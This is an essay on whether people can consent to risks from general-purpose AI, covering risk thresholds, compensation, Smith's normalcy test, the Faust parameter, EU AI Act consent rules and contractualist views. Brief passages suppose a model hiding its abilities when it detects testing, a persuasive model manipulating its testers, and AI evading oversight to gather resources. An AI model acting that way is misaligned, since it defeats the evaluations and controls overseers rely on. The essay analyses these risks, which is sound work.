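Almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of a man making toast, who runs a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If she has a right not to be exposed to any risk, however small, he infringes it whenever he makes toast without her permission. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

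They can't solve it by saying that only actual harm wrongs people. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the chamber turns out to be empty, and the man never learns of it. He was not harmed and felt no fear, but a bystander could rightly have used force to protect him. So people must have some right against risk that forbids playing Russian roulette on them but allows others to use a toaster.

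Smith describes two cases that challenge the obvious suggestion of a threshold, on which people have a right against high risks only. In one, the gunman picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance that he kills his victim is one in 600,000, and enough extra revolvers would make it lower than the risk from the toaster. It still seems wrong for him to pull the trigger for fun.

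The other case, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, involves a man with toxic waste to get rid of. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance, and the chance that at least one of them is harmed is about 63% if the risks are independent. A threshold between one in a million and one in a thousand would protect the neighbour by the pond but nobody by the river, so under it he should use the river.

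General-purpose AI looks a lot like the river. If a new model raised each person's yearly chance of losing her savings to fraud by one in a million, no individual would have much to complain about, but about 8,000 more people would lose their savings each year. The threshold looks even stranger for catastrophic risk. If it were one in 500,000, the figure Smith uses for illustration, a developer would need no one's consent for a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, because each person's risk would fall below the threshold. Häggström calculates that the expected number of deaths is again 8,000. He doesn't treat that calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous harm. But a test that requires no more consent for this model than for a toaster leaves out something important.

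A lower threshold for worse harms would help. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considers a threshold based on expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, but can't find a principled place to set it. People who believe in natural rights think it is wrong to steal even a penny, so they recognise no minimum size for a harm that is certain and have no obvious basis for a minimum when the harm is only possible. The philosopher Sune Holm makes a similar objection using the example of a stolen hairpin. He also thinks the problem of paralysis is probably fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

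### Rights that give way to good reasons

McCarthy gives up the threshold and accepts that every risk infringes a right, even the risk from making toast. He avoids prohibiting all risky action by saying that people may infringe rights when they have good enough reasons. If someone suddenly falls ill and can save his life only by taking a drug from a neighbour's stock, he may take it without asking. Smith objects that the reasons for making toast are trivial, and that a right they can override can't be worth much.

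Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason. He adds that they also have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk, because a general ban on such acts would take away too much of their freedom. This explains why people don't need permission for everyday acts such as making toast. The second right probably also covers asking a chatbot to plan a holiday. It is less clear that a company would lose too much freedom if it couldn't release a powerful model to hundreds of millions of people whenever it liked.

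Both views avoid paralysis, but neither resolves the taxi passenger's original complaint that she wasn't asked. The driver may still go ahead without her agreement if his reasons are good enough, and someone other than the passenger will have to judge whether they are. Similarly, an AI company that listed the diseases its model might cure would be giving the right sort of justification, and a person who never agreed could dispute only whether it was sufficient.

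### Paying instead of asking

Another way to avoid the veto is to let people impose risks as long as they pay for the damage. Nozick takes this seriously for cases in which asking first is impossible or extremely expensive, for example because nobody can find out in advance who will be harmed. Most third parties to AI are in this position. A developer may be nearly certain that criminals will use its model to defraud people but have no idea which people.

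He also gives several reasons why payment isn't always enough, one of which is fear. A man might envy a neighbour who broke his arm in a fall and collected $2,000. But if someone told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised the same sum, he would spend the month afraid. People who are never attacked feel this fear too, and nobody compensates them for it. So Nozick thinks a society may prohibit acts that people would fear even if they knew they would be fully compensated.

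Another reason is fairness. When a buyer and a seller bargain, they divide the gains between them. If the buyer can take the goods and just compensate the owner for his loss, the buyer keeps the whole gain. An AI company that compensated its victims afterwards would deprive them of the chance to negotiate a price or refuse.

Compensation could work for some of the smaller harms of AI, such as fraud losses, if investigators could trace them to a particular model. It fails for the largest harms because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

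Nozick considers paying everyone who bears the risk, whether or not they are harmed. If people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for $10, imposing that chance on eight billion people would cost $80 billion, which the richest companies could perhaps afford. At the same rate, a 1% chance would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly economic output. Even that is too low, since most people would want far more than $100,000 to accept a 1% chance of dying.

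Nozick discusses a scheme for ordinary life, taken from Charles Fried, in which people let each other impose "normal" risks of death without paying compensation, because each gains the freedom to impose the same risks on others. Drivers can make this trade, but very few people will ever release a frontier model. Most would therefore get no comparable freedom in return for the risk, although they might benefit from using the model.

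Holm objects to compensation on different grounds. He argues that if everyone who creates a risk owes something to those who bear it, people would owe money for all the ordinary things they do, and these debts would bring back the problem of paralysis. He thinks McCarthy's version of compensation has this result. The objection is weaker against AI companies, which make a few large decisions a year, keep records of them and employ accountants. A duty to insure against damage would hardly paralyse them as it would an individual who had to insure against everyday risks, such as using a toaster.

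### Risks that need no special explanation

Smith's own answer is that it matters how normal a harm would be, as well as how probable. He calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs an explanation over and above the act itself. If a neighbour dies because of a toaster, people will want to know whether the wiring was faulty, why the fire spread and why nobody raised the alarm. If the sleeping man dies in the game with 100,000 revolvers, no such explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be somewhere and it was as normal for it to be in that chamber as in any other. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts from which harm to them would be too normal an outcome, however improbable that harm is.

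This test gives the right answer in both the revolver and toast cases. Under it, a polluter also can't make a risk acceptable by spreading it over a million people, because if it would be normal for somebody in a group to come to harm, it must be normal for at least one particular member to come to harm. Smith suggests that the test matters because it tracks responsibility. The gunman is fully responsible for a death, however many revolvers he had, whereas the man making toast can cite a gas leak he knew nothing about.

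The test is useful for AI because nobody has reliable probabilities to put into the other tests. Suppose a criminal uses a model that can imitate any voice from a short recording to rob a grandmother. How this could happen would need no special explanation, so on a simple reading the developer infringed her right when it released the model. The developer will reply that the harm depended on someone else committing a crime. In one of Smith's variations on the river case, a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the water, so an injury would need explaining and would be partly the victim's own fault. The grandmother did nothing comparable to trespassing. But a developer with strong safeguards could fairly say that they serve the same purpose as the fence, and that misuse by someone who got past them would also need explaining.

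The test doesn't help much with extinction. People who think that powerful AI will by default pursue goals of its own would see human extinction as a normal outcome of building it. Others would want to know how a model got the necessary resources, why nobody noticed, and why the people running it couldn't switch it off. Both groups apply the same test but disagree about how AI works. Smith's proposal does at least shift the argument from percentages that nobody can check to mechanisms that researchers can investigate.

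These answers try to show which risks people may impose without permission, but they don't make consent easier to get. If a risk from AI does require permission, and compensation is impossible, each of the eight billion people who bear the risk can still veto it.

### The Faust parameter

People could try to state in advance how much risk they would accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in order to continue developing AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that humanity faces other existential threats and that AI might save it from some of them. Häggström doesn't name a figure for himself, but says it would be far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

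Aaronson's 2% is for AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately. If OpenAI may accept a 2% risk for GPT-5, it could presumably do so again for GPT-6, as could Anthropic and Google for their models. If each release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98 to the power n. This falls from 50.3% after 34 releases to 49.3% after 35, making extinction more likely than survival. To keep the total risk within 2% over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to be below about 0.06%.

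The risks may not be independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce models that stay under control, then surviving the first few releases is good evidence about the rest, and the total could remain close to 2%. But later models are more capable, so a danger that was absent at the tenth release might be present at the thirtieth. The calculation shows that someone who consents to one release at a time can end up with a total risk she would never have accepted, but it doesn't predict anything about actual models.

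The Faust parameter also raises the problem of the veto. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but not for a neighbour whose figure is zero. If developers had to respect everyone's figure, the lowest one in the world would set the limit. Using the average instead might expose half the population to more risk than they had agreed to.

### What could a developer disclose?

Even if eight billion people were ready to listen, a developer would have to tell them what they were agreeing to. It could describe the tests it ran, the failures it found and the safeguards it added, but it couldn't guarantee how the model would behave. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended". AISI had already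 warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

Häggström explains why more testing wouldn't fully solve this. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users kept finding new abilities in earlier models for many months after release. A developer's list of known risks would therefore be incomplete from the start. It might also be wrong, because a model that can tell when it is being tested may hide what it can do. Häggström goes too far when he calls such tests "strictly speaking, useless" for that reason, since a test can still reveal a danger that a model fails to hide. But a test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and members of the public reading a summary of the result wouldn't know how much to discount it.

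Testing also exposes people to risk before there is anything to disclose. Staff have to run a model to test it, and Häggström worries that a highly persuasive one could manipulate them. The Hugging Face break-in showed that testing can affect outsiders too.

A developer could admit its ignorance. OpenAI came close to this in 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 described the model as probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström compares this with a report from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Three physicists had studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. Both reports were fairly honest about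 what their writers knew and didn't know, but nobody presented either one to the people at risk and asked whether they agreed.

People can consent to a risk that nobody fully understands if they are told so, as volunteers in early drug trials are. But those volunteers know roughly what kind of harm to expect and who will suffer it, and doctors can stop the drug if something goes wrong. A consent form for a general-purpose model would have to read something like, "This may harm you in ways we can't describe, through people you have never met, and we may not be able to undo it." An adult could understand that sentence and knowingly accept the gamble, but it would give her very little help in deciding whether to do so.

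### Consent to a trial, but not to a launch

European law requires individual consent to AI in one situation. Under *Article 61* of the EU AI Act, a company that wants to test certain AI systems in real-world conditions must first get the freely given, informed consent of the people taking part. It must tell them the nature and aims of the test, any inconvenience, how long they will be involved, what their rights are, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. They can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and they are entitled to a copy of the dated consent.

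The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the consent rule unchanged and widened the range of products that companies may test in this way. Previously, companies could run such tests only on systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes sorting job applications. They can now also test high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and member states may allow tests in vehicles and aircraft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the wider provisions took effect on the same day as the consent rule.

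So a woman whose CV goes through a hiring system during a trial can refuse. Once the company has put the system on the market, Article 61 no longer applies, and an employer can use the same software on her next application without her consent, though the Act imposes other duties on both the company and the employer. The rule also protects only the "subjects" of a test, meaning those who take part in it, so other people whom the test might affect have no veto. It covers high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models as such, so a developer that lets the public try a new chatbot usually does not need anyone's consent under this article.

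There is a reasonable case for treating trials differently from sales. In a trial, a company uses people to find out whether something works, partly for the benefit of others, and consent prevents it from treating them as mere material. By the time a product goes on sale, the company should know whether it works. Medicines are handled roughly this way. The distinction suits a single-purpose hiring system better than a general-purpose model, whose developer keeps discovering what it can do long after millions of people have started using it. If trials need consent because of uncertainty, launching such a model needs consent too.

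An experiment on Reddit caused an outcry in 2025 because the researchers had not asked for consent. A team from the University of Zurich had spent several months posting AI-written comments in Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The team wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were. Some came from invented characters, including a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. The forum's users didn't know they were arguing with a machine or taking part in an experiment. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

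Part of the anger was about deception, which would have been wrong even without an experiment. But the moderators also objected that nobody had agreed to be a subject, and most research ethics boards would find that objection reasonable. The researchers had used models that anyone could rent, so a marketing firm or a political campaign could have posted the same comments. That would have broken the forum's rules, but no ethics board would have asked the firm or campaign about consent. The developers had not asked the forum's users for consent either before they released the models.

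The developers have a partial defence. The Zurich team chose the forum, wrote the instructions and acted on particular people, while a developer only supplies a tool, and whoever misuses it carries much of the blame. This defence is fair when the harm comes from a customer's decision, but it fails when a model does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, because then there is no one else to blame.

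## Consent inferred from use, and consent people would have given

Developers might argue that the public has already consented to AI by using it. More than a billion people use it, and ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch. Most of them signed up voluntarily, and anyone who thought the risks were too high could have chosen not to use it.

Sigal Samuel (2024), in *Objection 1* of an essay for the news site Vox, answers the claim that "our use is our consent". She argues that people who don't know AI's downsides can't give informed consent by using it, and she doubts that many know how much energy it takes. She also thinks that pressure undermines consent. She says she would not be on the social network X if it didn't seem important for her job, and she cites a survey in which many young people wished that social media platforms had never been invented but felt pressure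 to be on them. She points out that a person can agree to use one AI system without agreeing to the larger project of building a machine that is better than humans at reasoning in general.

Her point about energy is the weakest, because a user who learned how much electricity a chatbot uses might well keep using it. The survey matters more. A translator may pay for an AI system because rivals have one and clients now expect lower prices. The translator's subscription shows that she would rather have the system than be the only translator without it, but she might still wish that nobody had released it. Most users probably like AI more than she does, but we can't tell how many from the number of subscriptions.

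### When conduct counts as consent

Conduct can amount to consent. A woman who raises her hand when a vase is auctioned has agreed to pay for it if hers is the highest bid. She knows what the gesture means there, and she could have kept her hand down and lost only the chance to buy the vase. A man who walks into the same room and waves to a friend has not agreed to buy anything.

The philosopher John Locke relied on consent inferred from use to explain why people must obey governments they never expressly accepted. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he held that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory consents to its authority for as long as he does so, even if he only lodges there for a week or travels on the highway. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no free choice to leave his country.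 He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to the captain's rule by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons explains when silence can be consent. In his example, a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, because they knew he was asking, had time to object, and could have objected easily with little to lose. Simmons also distinguishes acts by which people consent from acts that only reveal their attitudes, and he thinks Locke confused the two. Someone who uses a highway may be glad to have it without having agreed to anything by using it.

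These arguments suggest that a person's conduct shows consent to AI only if she knows it will count as consent, has a real alternative, and can refuse without more hardship than she can reasonably bear.

### A subscriber, an employee and a non-user

A chatbot subscriber comes closest to meeting these conditions. She clicked to accept the terms of service, could have chosen a rival product or none, and can cancel at any time. But the technology writer Anil Dash (2025) argues in *The Internet of Consent* that no one consents to anything on the modern internet, partly because "You didn’t read the terms of service."

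Failing to read the terms matters less than Dash suggests. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent, because she knew it was a lease and had the chance to read it. The bigger problem is that the terms usually deal with matters between the company and its customer, such as payment, permitted uses and the chance of wrong answers. Even a subscriber who studied every clause would be a third party to the company's agreements with other customers.

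Cancelling her account wouldn't protect an AI user from what other people do with the model. If she would be equally exposed with or without an account, keeping it can't show that she accepts the exposure. In Hume's example, a man carried onto a ship while asleep could at least escape the captain's authority by jumping overboard, though he would die.

An employee whose company requires her to use AI is more like Hume's peasant. She can refuse only by risking her job, and how serious that risk is depends on her savings and on whether other employers have the same rule. Needing the money doesn't always invalidate consent, since a roofer who needs his wages can still agree to work on ladders. But he knew about the ladders when he took the job. If an employer introduces AI in a clerk's twelfth year, her staying in the job is weak evidence that she agrees to it. She probably never saw the developer's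 terms either, because her employer accepted them.

The grandmother who gets the fraudster's phone call may never have used AI. A defender of implied consent could say that she benefits from it indirectly, perhaps because her hospital uses it to read scans, and that she never objected. She would then be in much the same position as Locke's traveller on the highway. But she didn't know that anyone would treat her hospital visits as agreement, and nobody asked whether she objected, whereas Simmons's chairman did ask for objections. Refusing would also be hard. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains of AI systems "flooding the internet with slop", and a person who avoids every chatbot will still come across pages that chatbots wrote.

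Using AI can support a claim that someone consented to the ordinary risks of their own account, but not to the risks that subscribers share with everyone else. The billion users are still good evidence that many people find AI useful, which is relevant to whether it is worth its risks. A developer can cite those benefits when trying to justify a release, without claiming that users consented to it.

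### Comparing AI with risks people already take

Another way to infer consent is to look at how people respond to other dangers. If people have already accepted a technology with a similar level of risk, a government or company may infer that they accept the new one too. Pak-Hang Wong (2015) describes this approach in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, a study of proposals to counter climate change by deliberately altering the climate. Some writers estimate the acceptable level of risk from market behaviour, such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

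The engineer Chauncey Starr made an influential attempt at such comparisons in 1969. He estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Suppose a woman drives every day, knowing that it gives her a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. Her driving doesn't show that she would accept the same chance of death from an AI system that other people use. If Starr's ratio applied to her, she would accept only about one in ten million. Comparisons need to account for whether a risk is chosen or imposed, because that difference is central to consent.

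Wong's main objection is that the method needs an objective measure of risk to determine whether two technologies are similar. Nobody has such a measure for interventions whose probabilities are unknown, such as a new AI model or a new way to cool the planet. The method also assumes that people's values in one area of life carry over to others and stay the same over time. Wong adds that even if all this could be defended, the method would put experts in charge, because whoever held the correct measure could work out what the public had consented to without involving the public.

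### A hypothetical contract is no contract

Even if people have not consented to AI, they might have done so if asked. The standard objection to relying on such hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*. He was responding to John Rawls, who argued that self-interested people would choose his two principles of justice for their society if they were temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and ambitions. Dworkin grants that they would, but he writes that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all" and asks why it should matter to people who never made the choice.

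He gives the example of two people playing poker who find that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would surely have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility before the game, but he never actually agreed, so no promise binds him. The real argument for throwing in the hand is that doing so is fair, and that argument doesn't depend on what he would have agreed to.

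In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns it is valuable. A court could hardly force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have accepted that price on Monday. An AI company would be making the same mistake if it argued that people would have welcomed its model before they learned about the risks.

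Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent can matter in an emergency. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether he would agree to a transfusion if he were awake. The doctor is trying to respect what this particular man wants at the time, and if the man would have said yes, he loses nothing by not being asked. AI developers are seldom in the doctor's position. People exposed to AI want different things, and most of them are able to answer, so a developer could at least ask some of them instead of guessing.

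Contractualists, who think that right actions are those that can be justified to everyone, can accept Dworkin's point. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject, even if nobody has promised anything. The poker player who is about to win has only a selfish reason to reject a rule that hands dealt from a short deck are thrown in. He therefore can't reasonably reject it, and throwing in the hand is justifiable to him even if he objects.

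Wong worries that hypothetical consent then becomes redundant, since one could appeal directly to the values behind the test. This seems right as an objection to the word "consent". But the contractualist test still adds something to a calculation of total benefit, because the justification has to work for each person separately. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger (2018) gives the example of someone who can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare strangers a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann however many strangers there are, because they don't add the strangers' complaints together, and no single stranger has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

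### Judging a policy by each person's prospects

The headache case is easy because everyone knows what will happen to Ann. With most risks, nobody knows beforehand who will suffer. The philosophers Johann Frick and Aaron James therefore defend an *ex ante* approach, in which we judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person before the outcome is known. In the rival *ex post* approach, we judge it by how people fare in the outcomes themselves.

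Rüger describes Frick's example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. He supposes that life in full health is worth 10 to a child, life with one paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0.

| Vaccine | What happens to the million children | Expected value for each child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | 8 |
| 2 | Each has an independent 0.1% chance of dying, and otherwise recovers fully | 9.99 |
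| 3 | 1,000 children, already identified, die, and the rest recover fully | 0 for the 1,000, and 10 for the others |

If everyone gets Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. On the ex post approach, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so everyone should get Vaccine 1. Frick disagrees. If Ann were the only patient, a guardian who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2, because its expected value for her is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. The same is true for every other child. If Ann then dies, the doctors can truthfully tell her parents that they did what was best for her, given what anyone knew. If the doctors used Vaccine 3, they could not say this to the parents of the 1,000 identified children, so Frick would choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3.

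This argument avoids the problem with Dworkin's painting, because it relies on what people know when the decision is made, not on what they would have agreed to when they knew less. But the patients are children, so someone has to decide for them. If they were adults, Frick's calculation would be a good reason for a doctor to recommend Vaccine 2, but the doctor would still have to ask before injecting anyone.

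Rüger thinks the ex ante approach gives too much weight to not knowing who the victim is. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and someone else must choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one weak box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, their stronger glass will stop the bullets, but the people inside will be permanently disfigured. If the chooser can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will tell her to save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Counting an unharmed life as 10, a disfigured life as 9.5 and death as 0, each hostage's expected value is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante approach therefore favours killing the person in the weak box when the only difference is that nobody can see who it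 is.

Few people would accept a 1 in 26 chance of death to avoid being slightly disfigured, which makes the result look worse than it should. But Rüger notes that the numbers can be changed without affecting the argument, and with thousands of hostages, each would find the gamble more attractive.

For much of the harm from AI, such as fraud, developers seldom know in advance who the victims will be. If a developer avoids finding out that older people who live alone are most at risk, everyone's prospects will look equally good, and a crude ex ante test will be easier to pass. Frick's view of a similar vaccine case offers a partial answer. He thinks doctors may go ahead without identifying the victims only if a test to find them would cost more than anyone could reasonably expect them to spend. By that standard, a rich company that could cheaply study who is likely to lose money to voice fraud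 would have to do so before going ahead.

The ex ante approach also offers little to people after they have been harmed. If the policy was in their interest beforehand, they seem to have no complaint left, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises the approach for its treatment of victims. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. That would suit AI better, since it could account for the fear that, as Nozick pointed out, people may feel even if they are never harmed.

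### Unknown odds, uneven benefits and shared catastrophes

In the vaccine example, everyone knows the probabilities. When they are unknown, the ex ante approach can still give a clear answer if every plausible value leads to the same choice. Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 1 for each child if its chance of failure is below 20%, because at 20% its expected benefit (0.8 × 10) equals Vaccine 1's 8. Doctors who think it fails 0.1% of the time can therefore agree on Vaccine 2 with doctors who think it fails 5% of the time.

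The disagreement between experts matters more with AI. Suppose a new model will either raise the value of a person's life to 10 or kill her, and that value would be *b* without the model. The release improves her prospects only if the chance of death is below 1 − *b*/10. That limit is 2% for a healthy woman whose life is already at 9.8, and 50% for a seriously ill man at 5. If expert estimates of the danger ran from 0.1% to 20%, the man would do well to favour the release whichever expert was right, but the woman couldn't tell whether it was in her interest.

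Frick's argument is strongest when one option gives everybody better prospects than the alternatives. If a release improves the ill man's prospects but worsens the healthy woman's, the developer can't tell both of them that it did what was best for them. A contractualist then has to compare their complaints, and his may well be stronger, because he stands to lose his only chance of a cure. So the test doesn't always favour caution. But an illustrator who expects to lose her living and gain little from the model is owed a better justification than the average benefit to everyone.

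A defender of the release might say that the illustrator would have accepted the gamble if she hadn't known her occupation. Dworkin's reply to Rawls applies here too. Betting on a horse may be sensible before the race, but that is no reason to make someone take the same bet after the horse has stumbled at the first turn. The illustrator already knows her occupation, so the fact that she would have accepted the gamble without knowing it is no reason to impose it on her now.

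The ex ante approach works least well for disasters that would affect everyone. One model might give each person on earth an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying, while another might have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone together. Each person's chance of death is the same with either model, so the two look equally acceptable. A threshold for individual risks has the same defect.

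Looking at outcomes doesn't obviously help. Rüger suggests that an ex post contractualist should consider how likely the fatal outcomes are. With the first model, somebody is practically certain to die and have a very strong complaint. The second model might cause extinction, but there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will die. On that reasoning, the second model could be the safer choice.

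Contractualists can explain part of what is missing. A mother has a stronger personal reason to object to the second model than to a fatal accident, because the accident would usually leave her children alive and the model would kill them too. But people who are never born because humanity has died out can't complain, and contractualists don't count the loss of humanity itself as anyone's complaint.

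Frick accepts that his approach is sometimes not enough on its own. He imagines a choice between rescuing Jones, a trapped miner, and spending the money to cut other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, the safety work would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because a man facing certain death has a stronger claim than anyone facing a 3% risk. With 1,000 miners it would save 20, and he thinks that at some such number it becomes wrong to save Jones. He would then also consider the total loss of life, an addition Rüger calls ad hoc. The philosopher Tomi Francis rejects the usual versions of both approaches, and argues that it is sometimes right to prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people instead of certain harm of the same kind to a few.

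A catastrophe that kills everyone is a plausible case for such an exception, since no larger number of people could be at risk. But someone who forbids a release because of the total loss of life is no longer asking what each person could accept. The total loss of life is a good reason to stop the release, but it has little to do with actual or hypothetical consent.

### Wong's comparison with geoengineering

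Geoengineering is the closest case to AI in which someone has directly compared explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Like releasing a powerful AI model, this would expose people worldwide to effects that nobody can fully predict and individuals can't opt out of. It would also affect future generations.

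Wong finds serious difficulties with all three kinds of consent. Explicit consent fails for the same reasons an individual veto is unworkable for AI. Implied consent depends on doubtful comparisons between risks. Hypothetical consent is the easiest to put into practice, since nobody has to be asked, but it is unclear where its authority comes from. It also requires a description of the imagined choosers and their circumstances that everyone could accept. Wong doubts that such a description exists for a technology that could change the conditions of human life, because people have incompatible but reasonable ideas of what a good life is. The same doubt applies to AI that could replace most human work. Some people would think such a world had freed them, others would think it had left them with nothing worth doing, and perfect information about the risks would not settle the disagreement.

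Critics often infer that people can't consent to a technology because they can't directly decide about it. He calls this inference unwarranted because there is more than one model of consent, and he thinks people's choice of model depends on their political ideals. Explicit consent appeals to those who want citizens to take part in decisions directly. Following the anthropologist Steve Rayner, he links implied consent with markets and hypothetical consent with hierarchies. He doesn't conclude that geoengineering is illegitimate, or that consent has no place in governing it.

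This part of Wong's analysis carries over well. A company that points to its billion users is treating the public as customers, while a critic who complains that nobody asked her wants to be treated as a citizen. Counting subscriptions won't settle their dispute. But the fact that there are several models doesn't show that any of them succeeds, and Wong's own objections leave much of the critic's case standing.

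Wong describes two ways to decide which kind of consent to use, but does not choose between them. People could first defend a political ideal and then adopt the kind of consent that fits it, although they are unlikely to agree on an ideal, especially across countries. Or they could fit the kind of consent to each technology and to the beliefs of the people it affects. The second approach may work better for AI than for sulphate particles, because individuals can at least refuse some uses of AI, while the particles would affect the whole planet however people used them. But somebody has to decide which kind of consent suits each use, and a company deciding for itself would have a strong incentive to choose the kind it has already obtained.

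Unlike geoengineering, AI is something people subscribe to, so the argument that use implies consent has some force for AI that it lacks for spraying sulphate particles. Spraying would also be a deliberate act with one main purpose, which a government could describe and debate before spraying began, whereas general-purpose AI has no single main purpose and is already in use.

Wong mentions a proposal by David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer to replace explicit consent to geoengineering with legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their rights. He thinks this depends on hypothetical or implied consent, but he also suggests another reading, on which people consent to a system of governance and delegate the decisions to it, much as biobank donors do. That reading would require actually asking people for their consent.

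## Whether broad consent can be carried over from biobanks to AI

Wong's suggestion that people might consent to a system of governance, as biobank donors do, gives defenders of AI deployment an argument by analogy:

1. Broad consent is valid when people know its purpose and limits, who will make the later decisions and how they can leave.
2. Developers could deploy general-purpose AI on terms that meet those conditions.
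3. So the public could give valid broad consent to the deployment of general-purpose AI.

If broad consent can be carried over to AI, developers don't have to list every future use or go back to the public before each release. The argument is only that the public could agree, so the fact that nobody has asked them is not an objection.

The first premise assumes that people can delegate decisions without knowing how they will turn out. Hofmann would reject this, but if it is true, the argument depends on the second premise. The four conditions that premise refers to aren't enough to test it, because biobanks have other features that make broad consent reasonable, even though the consent form doesn't need to mention them. For example, the donor herself bears most of the risk, and the risk is usually small.

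| | A biobank donor | A person exposed to general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Mostly the donor who signs, and to some extent her relatives | Everyone, including people who have never used AI |
| How severe it is | A leak of private information, or research she thinks is wrong | Anything from a bad answer to human extinction |
| Whether purposes are bounded | Health research, though people disagree about what that includes | Any use that the law and the developer don't prohibit |
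| Whether the decision-maker is independent | A committee judges other people's studies | The developer judges its own model |
| Whether people can leave | She can keep her sample out of future studies | She can close her account but is still exposed to other people's use |
| Whether anyone can detect use outside the scope | Researchers apply beforehand and usually publish afterwards | Developers can monitor their own servers, but not copies that others run |

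### People who never sign

A defender of the analogy can reply that biobanks also affect a donor's relatives, who never signed anything, and few people think this makes her consent worthless. But the relatives' exposure is small, and it results from something the donor was entitled to do with her own blood. With AI, even if every user signed a perfect consent form, most of the world's population would not have consented.

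*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) discusses people who influence AI systems and are affected by them but have no direct contract with them. It describes participation as a ladder on which people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have a real say in the outcome. Developers have few opportunities to meet these people, so it is hard even to inform them. The 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers interviewed for the paper talked mostly about data, but informing the people affected is harder when the issue is risk. A company can at least try to trace the people whose writing it used, but it has no list of the people a fraudster might phone.

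Severe consequences don't rule out open-ended consent, since people sometimes delegate decisions with terrible stakes. A woman who appoints her sister as her health-care proxy may be letting her decide whether doctors keep her alive. But she has known her sister all her life, and her sister's decisions are only about her. The more people stand to lose, the more they need to know about whoever is deciding for them, and most know very little about the staff of AI companies.

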